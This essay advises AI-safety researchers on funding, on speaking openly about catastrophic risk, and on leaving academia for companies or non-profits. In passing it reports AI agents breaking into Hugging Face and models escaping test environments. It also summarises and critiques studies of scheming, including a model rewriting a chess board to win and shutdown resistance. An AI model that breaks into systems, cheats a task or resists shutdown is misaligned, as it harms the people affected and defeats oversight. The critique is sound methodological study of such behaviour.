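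One-year funding is better spent on things that take a year. It can support a fifth-year student until graduation, extend the contract of a postdoctoral researcher who already knows the project, or pay an engineer to turn a prototype into a tool that others can use. A professor who wants to use it to hire a new student should first ask the department for a written guarantee of funding for the remaining four years. Many departments already give one, in which case the worst outcome is that the student has to do a lot of teaching.

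### When one donor pays for everything

The calculation with two funding sources holds only if they fail independently. If both depend on the same donor, one decision can end both, and the student's chances fall back towards 24%. This is easy to overlook in AGI safety because the same money arrives by several routes. Transformer notes that a small, close group of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of the field's training, including MATS, and that people move among the donors, the non-profits and the companies. A professor might have three seemingly separate relationships that all depend on Coefficient: a grant from it, a student who came through a programme it funds, and a collaborator at a non-profit it supports.

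Even the public programmes have ties to private funders and AI companies. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the NSF's programme, and the partners in Britain's Alignment Project included Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic. A researcher who wants independent support has to find out where the money originally comes from and who must approve the next round.

Concentrated funding also affects what people study. When most applicants write for the same few programme officers, they tend to converge on what those officers find promising, as critics say happened with mechanistic interpretability. Donors respond that for years nobody else would pay for the work. Without them there would have been less research, and a large donor with a strong view can also fund a subject that every panel would reject, as was the case for nearly the whole field in 2016. This defence is weaker now that governments fund some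 of the same topics, but it still holds for agent foundations.

Relying only on government funding is no safer than relying only on philanthropy. Between 2023 and 2026, American agencies opened a safety programme and archived it, dismissed the word "safety", and renamed the testing institute twice. A researcher with one grant of each kind is better protected than someone with two of the same kind, because the events that would end a federal programme are largely unrelated to those that would change a philanthropist's mind. The two funders will expect different reports, and the researcher has to be able to show each funder the report written for the other.

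## How openly should a researcher state a fear of catastrophe?

A researcher can honestly leave a fear of catastrophe out of a paper, but keeping it out of years of conversation with supervisors, colleagues and students is harder. Speaking openly is probably less risky in 2026 than ever before, at least in a university, but the risk still depends on who is listening and what power they have over the speaker.

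### The case for waiting

A doctoral student relies on one or two senior people for money, references and approval of the thesis. If one of them thinks talk of extinction is silly, the student may find out only after bringing it up, and even a remark over lunch can get back to whoever writes the next reference. A student who waits a year can first become known for careful experiments, and colleagues may then take the worry more seriously. Marius Hobbhahn's conversations in 2022 went badly when he began with extinction, which suggests that the order matters.

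Another risk is being wrong in public. Someone who tells their department in 2026 that AI will kill everyone by 2030 may well come up for tenure in 2032, after the prediction has failed. Stating a 10% chance is safer, because survival wouldn't refute it, but colleagues may still remember it as a failed prediction.

Company staff have had a further reason to wait before speaking publicly. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* describes a 2024 report, commissioned by the US State Department, for which worried employees spoke in private. Many of these employees expected to lose their say in later decisions if they went public.

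Researchers who put off stating a fear of catastrophe for the sake of their careers will usually have a new reason to wait at each stage. The student becomes a postdoc who needs a job, then an assistant professor who needs tenure, then an associate professor who needs a promotion. A researcher who means to speak eventually should probably decide in advance when.

### How silence misleads colleagues and students

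Silence also does harm, mostly to other people. Suppose a department has 20 professors, and eight of them privately think AI could cause a catastrophe but have never said so. Each of the eight hears nothing from the other 19 and concludes that only 5% of the department is worried, when the true figure is 40%.

Suppose also that each of the eight will speak only after a certain number of colleagues have. The first needs one, the second needs two, and so on up to eight, so at present nobody speaks. If the department hires someone who talks about the subject freely, the first joins in. Two people have then spoken, which is enough for the second, and eventually all eight speak. But if the first had needed two colleagues instead of one, the new hire would have changed nothing.

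Students looking for a mentor have the same problem. If a student asks three of the original 20 professors at random, and the worried ones always answer frankly, the student has an 81% chance of finding at least one worried professor. If each worried professor is frank only a quarter of the time, the chance drops to 27%. A student who finds none may decide that nobody in the department could supervise the work.

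These numbers are invented, and a quiet colleague may simply not be worried. Only 3.4% of the researchers in the London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. The same arithmetic can apply to sceptics. In a research group where everyone seems to fear AGI, perhaps because a worried donor funds the group, a member who thinks the danger is exaggerated may keep quiet and feel just as alone.

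In a 2022 forum discussion, people worried about AGI tried to explain why the subject spread so slowly in machine learning. One argued that worried researchers rarely told their colleagues because they didn't want to sound strange, thought colleagues might hear an attack on the field, and had few examples of scientists deciding that some work should wait. They also wanted to present AI as important while sounding sober, which is hard when discussing its future in detail. Some avoided the problem by arguing about the definition of AGI, and others by saying only that AGI would come "someday".

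Other participants explained the silence differently. One thought that nobody had made the case clearly enough, and that such a drastic claim should require strong evidence. Another doubted that clearer arguments would help, because people find it hard to accept that their own job does harm. Someone from a large technology company said that engineers who struggled to get a model to do anything useful couldn't imagine it improving itself. That was a fair description in 2022, but it doesn't explain the silence well now that models have broken out of their test environments.

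### Saying it plainly

The first writer's remedy was for worried people to be much blunter. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, had made a fuller case for this a year before the events of 2026, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025). He argues that listeners notice embarrassment, so a speaker who seems ashamed of the worry teaches them to dismiss it. He recalls a dinner at which he had urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that the process could start within three years.

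Soares also cites the response to the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most of the people they asked in AI, where a researcher's colleagues work, declined to comment. His evidence therefore supports being open with officials more than it supports being open with a tenure committee.

One commenter replied to Soares that it is a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. The listener may feel stupid or decide that the speaker is an ideologue, and either way won't mention the real objection. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend a belief is obvious. Another commenter, who rejects the view in the book's title, suggested choosing a position one can state without embarrassment, such as that the risk is real and society should do more about it. That advice seems right for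 a department. A researcher could say plainly, "I think this could go catastrophically wrong, and I know many people here don't," which leaves a colleague free to disagree.

### What tenure protects

Tenure protects the job of a professor who tells a newspaper that AI may kill everyone. An American university can normally dismiss a tenured professor only for reasons such as serious misconduct, neglect of duty, a financial emergency or the closure of a programme.

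A tenured professor still depends on others for grants, promotion, laboratory space and students. The American psychology professors who feared ostracism much more than dismissal probably judged their risks about right. Tenure also doesn't protect the professor's students and postdocs, who will apply for jobs with recommendation letters from someone known for predicting catastrophe.

Untenured staff also have academic freedom in principle, but a department can often let a contract lapse without giving a reason anyone could check. So it makes sense for tenured professors to speak first, and one frank person was enough in the invented department.

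### Speaking from inside a company

Company employees have no tenure, and well before 2026 they were arguing about whether to speak publicly. Some people had joined AI companies to reduce the risk but would prefer a ban on AGI, and Bagiński and Buteau, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, urged them to say so publicly. A Google DeepMind researcher disagreed in the comments, calling a ban politically unrealistic and expecting a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy people inside the company and reduce its author's influence. The researcher thought an internal memo might achieve more. The researcher also thought an employee who kept saying inflammatory things on podcasts would probably lose permission to give interviews, and might be fired for continuing against instructions.

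The critic who answered thought this reasoning misled governments. If the people closest to the technology always sound cheerful, politicians will assume it is under control. The critic guessed that even 12 respected people in one company could change what others felt able to say. The DeepMind researcher doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter when Geoffrey Hinton had already done so and the companies' chief executives had not called for a halt.

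Not all the employees who joined the discussion sounded alarmed. One from OpenAI said dangerous superintelligence was probably humanity's greatest threat, but thought it had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering people in the next few decades. Openness can also show outsiders this kind of disagreement, which they would otherwise have to guess at.

### Coxon's resignation

The argument was partly tested on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but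 carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to compete would lead to later. His resignation was therefore a protest against the race and did not expose any particular wrongdoing.

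Coxon also complained that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, though he had heard the same people express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Some of his colleagues agreed. One Anthropic employee wrote in an internal message that "Jacob took the group chat public," according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*.

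Others soon followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon without resigning. He put the chance of extinction above 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed.

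This looks a lot like the invented department after its new arrival, and suggests the DeepMind researcher underestimated what a few employees could do. But Coxon was not the only cause. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and staff at several companies had been meeting since to discuss what to do. The resignation may mostly have led people to voice fears that the break-in had already created.

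It also had a clearer effect on what companies said than on what they did. Both Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models that month, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. Candour did not always persuade people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many took Hubinger's post for a blunder, or for fear marketing a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

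Coxon later said at a Stanford event, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving," according to NDTV. He had not been convinced that he would achieve less by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back to an AI company. He had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he kept his OpenAI shares, which he agreed were "blood money" when his interviewer pressed him about them.

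Hubinger's case partly supports the doubt, because he gave much the same warning and could still act on it from his position. But he was replying to Coxon's resignation, which had already drawn enormous attention, and the same words might have gone almost unnoticed a week earlier. Also, Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so his leaving took nobody away from safety research.

### Palisade's interviews

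Later in September, Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, released filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade had recorded 22 people and published 12 of the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he called "ridiculously high".

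Asked why he stayed, Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only one of the 12 who had worked at Anthropic, had left because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious, since a lab pays her salary. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, interviewees also said the companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

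Palisade acknowledges that the interviews aren't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to agree, and safety staff are over-represented. The latest AI Impacts survey is a better guide to how common the fear is, though only about a tenth of those invited replied. AI Impacts collected answers from 1,489 researchers in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss was 10%, and the mean was 18%.

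The interviews are more informative about who feels free to talk. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that such interviews tend to come from former employees, because cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission discourage current ones, especially at Anthropic. He takes this as evidence against the theory that talk of extinction is marketing, since a company that wanted the publicity would be unlikely to discourage its staff from speaking. His point is good but not decisive, because a company might like a reputation for worrying about safety and still want to choose who voices those worries in public.

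### Whom California's law protects

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, including about extinction. Semafor's *AI workers warn that companies are silencing their concerns* (2024) reports that they also thought legal protections for whistleblowers were too weak. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of that complaint.

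SB 53 applies to companies that develop the most advanced models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects only employees with contracts under California law. All of these employees are protected if they report that a company has broken SB 53's rules. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected if they report a catastrophic risk when no rule has been broken.

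Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of this kind.

Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. *California § 1107.1*, as published by Counsel Stack, covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's own superiors, and other covered employees with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. A company may not forbid such a report by contract or retaliate against the person who makes it. According to the California Legislature, large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and a court can award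 legal fees to an employee who sues and wins.

Journalists and the public are not on the list, so SB 53 would not have protected Coxon's posts if he had stayed at Anthropic. As a pretraining researcher, he probably wasn't a covered employee anyway. A belief that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years would also be hard to present as a specific danger. The law doesn't protect professors or doctoral students unless they also work for one of these companies.

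Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the definition of a covered employee as unprecedented and too narrow. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch also find the protections inadequate as written, but think the state could do much to fix them by interpreting the law generously.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 showed how uncertain the limits on openness are. Korbak says the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He also says that talking to METR was his job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information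 and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But METR isn't among SB 53's listed recipients either, and an employee who has read about the case may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's question. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang similarly warned that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next.

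### When a career depends on a prediction

A public statement is also hard to take back, particularly for someone who earns a living from it. In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, the blogger Guzey argues that people in such careers would lose their work and much of their standing if the risk went away, so they have a reason to go on believing in it. He compares them to a government department that every year reports progress on its problem, says the problem is more pressing than ever, and asks for more staff.

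Guzey admits that the core of his argument is almost metaphysical, since he believes that paying attention to something brings more of it into the world. The point about incentives doesn't depend on this belief. He also concedes that working to stop an asteroid due to hit Earth in ten years would be amazing, but says this is because people would solve the problem and move on rather than make a career of it.

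Some astronomers do make a career of studying asteroids, and they withdraw their warnings readily. In February 2025 they put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 3%, and about a week later further observations had reduced it to almost zero. They could withdraw the warning without embarrassment because telescope observations had answered the question. Nobody has an instrument that can do the same for AI, so Guzey's worry applies more strongly to AGI safety than to his own example.

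The usual reply is that sceptics can have career incentives too. A professor who has told students for twenty years that superintelligence is science fiction would lose face by changing their mind. Neither side can prove the other wrong by pointing to its incentives. A worried researcher can, however, say early on what would change their forecast. For example, they might say that they will worry much less if, by 2029, auditors can reliably find the hidden goals that other researchers have planted in advanced models. A sceptic could likewise name a result that would alarm them.

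### Between silence and campaigning

The easiest option is to answer honestly when asked and otherwise get on with the work. A professor can go slightly further by adding a line to a personal web page inviting students to discuss risks from very capable AI. That would help a student find a mentor, and few colleagues are likely to read it.

An anonymous poll would solve the invented department's problem without exposing anybody. The eight would learn how many they were, and the sceptics would learn that they were a majority. AIWI runs an anonymous survey for people inside AI companies, who don't have to name their employer. Employees can also talk to a journalist without being named, as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic did for an Axios report described in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Readers then learn that the worry exists but can't judge who holds it, and the employee may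 still be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Objecting inside a company can work because staff are hard to replace. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies listen partly because many people in them want to do the right thing, and partly for fear of losing talent if employees decide they work for the bad guys. A junior academic has much less of this leverage.

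Applicants for a doctorate have some leverage in the few weeks between receiving an offer and accepting it. During that time, they can tell the supervisor something like: "I'd like to study how models behave when they think nobody is watching, partly because I think very capable AI could be catastrophic. Would you be comfortable supervising that?" The supervisor doesn't have to agree about the catastrophe. A good answer might be that the forecast sounds far-fetched but the experiments sound worthwhile, and the applicant could then ask whether the group would let a student spend most of the thesis on them. If the supervisor says no, the applicant can still go elsewhere, which is much harder in the third year. Someone with only one offer has more to lose, and might first ask the supervisor's current students how the group treats unusual ideas.

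## When is it better to leave for a company or a non-profit?

A researcher whose supervisor or department won't accept the work can move to an AI company or a non-profit. Leaving is usually better for someone who expects AGI within a few years, has a firm offer, and can't do the work in their current position. It is usually worse for someone who hopes to contribute mainly by training other people. Much of the published advice dates from 2021 and 2022, when universities were less welcoming to the field, so some of it no longer holds.

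### Krueger's case for a university

In March 2021 David Krueger had just accepted a tenure-track post at Cambridge, though many people who worried about AGI would have told him to join a company. In *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), he guessed that he could train about ten new researchers in five years at a university, compared with about three in a company. He accepted that companies had more resources and fewer chores, and that employees of the company that built AGI might influence what it did.

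He also expected a professor to have more public influence. A post at a leading university carried more status than a research job in industry, many academics distrusted employees of big technology companies, and those companies restricted outspoken advocacy. He thought radical regulation was probably necessary and doubted that companies would support rules that threatened their business. Tenure would give him much better job security. He admitted that temperament mattered too, since he didn't much like coding and didn't want a boss.

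The estimate of ten researchers looks high for a new professor. Krueger later found that Cambridge let him supervise at most eight doctoral students at once. If each takes four years, a full group produces two graduates a year, or ten in five years. But a new professor starts with no students, and if he recruits two a year, only four will have finished by the end of the fifth year. Krueger's estimate may also have included postdocs and master's students.

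Because of this delay, the main dispute was about how soon AGI would arrive. Krueger thought a university began to look clearly better over five to ten years, and agreed with a reader who suggested ten to fifteen for someone just starting a doctorate. He was pessimistic about anyone's chances of preventing a catastrophe if AGI came sooner, so he preferred to plan for the case in which there was time to act.

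Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher whom the podcast TalkRL introduces as the editor of the Alignment Newsletter, disagreed in the comments. He expected the field to grow mostly through good research that gave other people problems to work on, and pointed out that students could learn to do research in an ordinary doctoral programme. He thought early research mattered more than later research and that he could do it better and faster in industry. He also counted a higher salary as an advantage even for an altruist, who could give it away. He found public influence the most persuasive argument for universities.

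The disagreement about mentoring is over what the students would have done otherwise. If a student of Krueger's would have written a similar thesis elsewhere, Krueger's supervision added little. That was unlikely in 2021, when few professors would have supervised such a thesis. It is more likely now, although the field still has too few experienced mentors.

### What Krueger did next

In September 2022, a year into the job, Krueger wrote that people often asked him why anyone would still choose academia when AGI might come soon, only companies had the best models, and universities rewarded work on less relevant topics. He replied that universities were still the best places to train people quickly and give them a credential, that open models were coming, and that companies seemed keen to collaborate with academics. He admitted that he had worked with large models less than he wanted. A DeepMind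 researcher corrected his impression that company staff found such models awkward to use.

He saw a good chance that within about five years AGI safety would be mainstream enough to be a good career move for an academic. That forecast has held up well, judging by recent conference papers and university hiring.

He was enjoying the job far more than his doctorate, which he had done among people who didn't understand or care about his subject. He suggested that students with the same worry coordinate to join the same departments. His experience suggests that the choice of group can matter as much as the choice between a university and a company.

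Krueger has since worked in government and campaigning. CIFAR's *David Krueger* lists him as a former research director at what is now Britain's AI Security Institute and as holding a research chair in Montreal since 2025. Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that he left the institute in early 2024 after six months and has since described many of the methods as "silly" and "BS". In 2025 he founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and he took leave from his university for 2026.

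He told the podcast For Humanity that he now thinks people have less than five years to change course. That should favour industry by the test he set in 2021, but he also said then that the choice depended on whether a person expected to achieve more through research or through influencing others. In *AI is not inevitable*, he calls the barriers to stopping the race political, not technical, and says he doesn't know whether his plan is the best one. If he is right about the barriers, a research job at a company would be wrong for him even if AGI comes soon.

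Krueger gave up some of the security he had valued when he started a non-profit. He asked for $1.5 million on the donation site Manifund (*Evitable*) and had raised $5,182 there by the start of 2026, though that was only one source of money. His post in Montreal gives him something to return to. But the closure of Bostrom's institute at Oxford suggests that universities protect individuals better than institutes.

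### Does the pressure to publish help?

The 2022 forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* started a broader debate about whether the field belonged in universities. It called for more peer-reviewed papers and fewer independent researchers. The post argued that writing papers would force people to turn vague worries into concrete problems, and that universities had the experts and mentors to help solve them.

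One critic replied that the pressure to publish leads researchers to choose questions they can answer quickly with current systems and neglect slower, less certain work on the hardest parts of alignment. The critic expected AGI to differ a good deal from the machine learning of 2022 and thought a few exceptional researchers would achieve more than many good ones. The critic also wrote that academia might solve alignment in 100 years, but the world needed a solution in ten.

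The post's writer conceded that some researchers would chase easy results, but thought this better than being unable to measure progress at all. The writer believed that breakthroughs come to people who understand a problem in detail. The writer also thought universities could keep advancing even with many mediocre people, whereas the forums relied on a few unusually talented ones and would fill up with crackpots if they grew.

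The critic was right about the incentive, but the objection to studying current systems is much weaker now that those systems do real damage. The argument still has force for agent foundations, where proving a theorem may take longer than a grant lasts.

A third participant thought each project should go wherever it fits best. Only some safety questions suit a university, and a person with a faculty job is in a different position from someone without a degree. The participant also doubted that funding a professorship in AGI safety would work, because a university might take the money, carry on as before and mention "AGI safety" in its press releases. It would be safer to fund a particular professor's project.

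Researchers disagreed in a similar way in the replies to Krueger's 2022 update. One had often heard that a subject was impossible to publish on and had rarely found this true, though an unfamiliar idea took more work to explain and justify. Another worried that demanding rigour would kill ideas too early, and that nobody would notice the loss. The first suggested a sensible compromise in which researchers can present a new idea informally, but somebody needs to do experiments or write down definitions once a large literature exists and its writers are talking past one another.

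Supporters of academia also value its effect on students. Bau (2025) argued that companies exist to provide value to customers, while academia's role is "to create purpose in the minds of students and in society". A professor may persuade a class that a problem matters, which a publication list would not show.

### What companies offer and withhold

Companies pay several times a doctoral stipend and have computing power that no university can match. Their staff may also work on models that outsiders can't see. But some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics, so an applicant should ask which models the team can use and whether it can retrain them.

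In 2021 a reader asked Krueger whether a researcher would have more influence inside the company that eventually built very powerful AI. Krueger agreed, but said it was hard to know which company that would be. The leading companies are easier to identify now, which strengthens the case for joining one.

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being fairly well insulated from its commercial side. But starting around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish. Another former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts. Comments from outside the research team were mostly about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right.

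According to this former employee, the review affected research long before anyone had a draft, because people avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Both accounts come from people who left, one of them anonymous, and companies have legitimate secrets to protect. Still, a safety researcher who leaves a university to escape sceptical reviewers may face more powerful reviewers at a company that sells the product being studied.

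Not all safety jobs at these companies involve research. In late 2025 MATS, the training programme for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees distinguished research roles, which test new ideas, from implementation roles, which build those ideas into products without making the products worse at anything else. Companies fill many implementation roles from their existing engineering staff, so these roles are hard to get straight after a doctorate.

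### Non-profits and working alone

Non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to combine a company's speed with something close to academic freedom. Some, such as METR, can also study models that universities can't. The main weakness of these groups is that most depend on the same few donors.

Somebody who leaves a university to find a better mentor may not find one. MATS' interviewees said that the field has far more promising juniors than senior people able to supervise them, so organisations hire those who need little supervision. The shortage helps established academics. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck, because the job needs some knowledge of the field, management experience and skill with people. A professor who has run a lab has at least the last two, and could be more useful to a non-profit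 than a very talented new graduate.

Independent researchers, who live on grants or savings, can choose their own problems and start immediately. In the 2022 debate, one participant argued that a few of them had made more progress than anyone in academia. But they lack a credential and, perhaps more importantly, a colleague who can vouch for them. MATS found that a recommendation from a trusted person who has worked with the candidate outweighs credentials, interviews and even publications. Generic academic references count for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

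Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. That saves a small team time, but it puts people from unsympathetic departments at a disadvantage, because their referees are unlikely to know anyone in the field.

### How hard it is to get in

Training programmes let newcomers get to know the people whose references count, but places are hard to get. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, or one in 18, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring from spring 2026, reports that many of the field's fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It still forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one this year.

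MATS offers generous terms. Its winter and summer 2027 rounds each come with a $19,200 stipend, free housing and meals, and $24,000 for computing. The summer round lasts twelve weeks, so the stipend comes to about $1,600 a week. In autumn 2026, MATS was paying $5,000 a month. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December, according to MATS. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that summer, which is far fewer students per mentor than in a typical university lab.

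MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Not all of this is due to the programme, since it picks people who were likely to succeed anyway. Little comparable information is available about other fellowships, some of which are short or remote. Nobody knows how many of this year's 2,000 or more graduates will find jobs.

A rejection is weaker evidence about a candidate than it seems. In the analysis of MATS's admissions, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings that mentors later gave participants, depending on the round. A commercial coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. Only successful applicants were rated, and they are probably more alike than the whole pool, so the comparison understates how well the process separates strong candidates from weak ones. Still, many applicants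 must narrowly miss out. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how an applicant with no machine-learning experience on their CV got into a group run by OpenAI's safety team.

Getting a first job may become harder. MATS's interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work, because AI is taking over much of the coding. They expected to value people who can choose good research questions and judge AI's output. A doctorate is one of the few places where somebody can spend years learning to choose research questions, if the adviser allows it.

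### A field that checks its own work

People who leave academia also leave behind colleagues with no stake in the field's assumptions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines what can go wrong without such colleagues in research on "scheming", where an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers don't share. Most of the team worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, and they wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously.

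They compared this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers raised chimpanzees almost like their own children and collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimp called Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded his own chimp's sessions and counted every sign. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right answers, and that much of the other signing looked like the chimp making signs until it got food. Funding for ape language research collapsed after he published his results.

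Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the papers on AI scheming, most of whose authors already thought AGI might come soon. As far as they could tell, none of the main papers had been through formal peer review. They criticised the papers' reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated language. One study's definition of cheating at chess, for example, included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. The finding still looked sound for one OpenAI model, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

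They also suggested a useful test. Researchers often give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task no matter what and to shut down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. The same experiment could ask a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its behaviour over shutdown may be ordinary confusion rather than a drive to survive.

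A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed about controls, but argued that different experiments need different standards. Estimating how often a model misbehaves requires a careful comparison, while one clear case is enough to disprove a claim that it never does. The researcher also defended words such as "pretend", partly because lay readers would struggle to follow the papers without them, and objected to the suggestion that a study of blackmail had hidden how contrived its scenario was.

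The reply is right about single cases, and by late 2026 incidents outside tests had shown that AI systems can do serious unrequested harm. But the reply doesn't help establish how often they will do so or why, which a regulator or a worried colleague is likely to ask. Terrace's counting is still the right model for answering those questions.

Peer review alone wouldn't have fixed these papers. Reviewers in machine learning are overworked, and ICML has had to condemn the use of ChatGPT to write reviews. Contact with people from other fields is a more valuable benefit of being at a university. A psychologist down the corridor might have asked about the dessert. Researchers who move to a non-profit can still ask such people to criticise their work, but they will have to seek them out.

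### A student with two years left

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the date of AGI matters. A doctoral student has two years left and an offer of a safety job at a company or non-profit. A year in that job counts as 1. The student's adviser is sceptical, and about half of each remaining year would go on work the student thinks unimportant, so a year at the university counts as 0.5. After finishing the doctorate, the student would do better work, worth 1.25 a year. Only work done before AGI arrives counts.

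If AGI is three years away, leaving now is worth 3 × 1 = 3, and finishing first is worth (2 × 0.5) + (1 × 1.25) = 2.25. If AGI is fifteen years away, leaving is worth 15 and finishing is worth (2 × 0.5) + (13 × 1.25) = 17.25. The two choices are worth the same if AGI is six years away. The last column of the table shows the effect of an adviser letting the student work on AGI safety full-time, so that a university year also counts as 1.

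| Years until AGI | Leave now | Finish, sceptical adviser | Finish, willing adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 15 | 15 | 17.25 | 18.25 |

For a student with a willing adviser, finishing the degree is better than leaving, even if AGI is only three years away. A student who is about to quit might therefore do better to change advisers or renegotiate the thesis.

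The result also depends heavily on how much the doctorate improves later work. If it improves that work by 10% instead of 25%, a student with a sceptical adviser should finish only if AGI is more than twelve years away. If it adds nothing, the student should leave however far away AGI is. MATS's interviews suggest that the credential itself adds little at safety organisations, where references matter more. But it matters a great deal for anyone who might want to be a professor, because universities rarely hire professors without a doctorate.

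Most students aren't sure when AGI will come. Suppose the student with the sceptical adviser and the original 25% thinks three years and fifteen years are equally likely. Leaving is better by 0.75 years' work if AGI comes in three years, and finishing is better by 2.25 if it comes in fifteen. The student should therefore finish unless a year's work counts more than three times as much in the three-year case.

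One reader of Krueger's 2022 update argued that each person's work will matter less if AGI takes a long time, because far more people will have joined the field by then. This reader guessed that each decade of delay divides the value of a person's work by about ten, and another guessed three to five. Even a factor of three per decade comes to about 3.7 over the twelve years between the student's two dates, which would narrowly favour leaving. Krueger thought the opposite was plausible, because the problem may be hopeless if AGI is very close. Nobody can measure either effect, so a student whose decision depends on them can reasonably go by the quality of the offer and of the adviser.

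### Which moves can be reversed

Moving from a university to a company is easy to postpone. One of Krueger's readers pointed out in 2021 that people who try for a professorship and fail can usually still become research scientists in industry, losing perhaps two years to a postdoc. A doctoral student can also spend a summer on a fellowship without leaving their program, and many universities allow a longer leave of absence.

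Going back to academia is harder than leaving it. Some computer scientists call the move into industry a one-way street, because people stop publishing once they no longer need papers to graduate or win promotion, and universities hire largely on publications. But some people do return. Henley, a computer scientist outside AI safety who asked why people "treat a job like a marriage", left academia, returned and then left again for a big company. Someone who hopes to return is better off on a team that publishes regularly.

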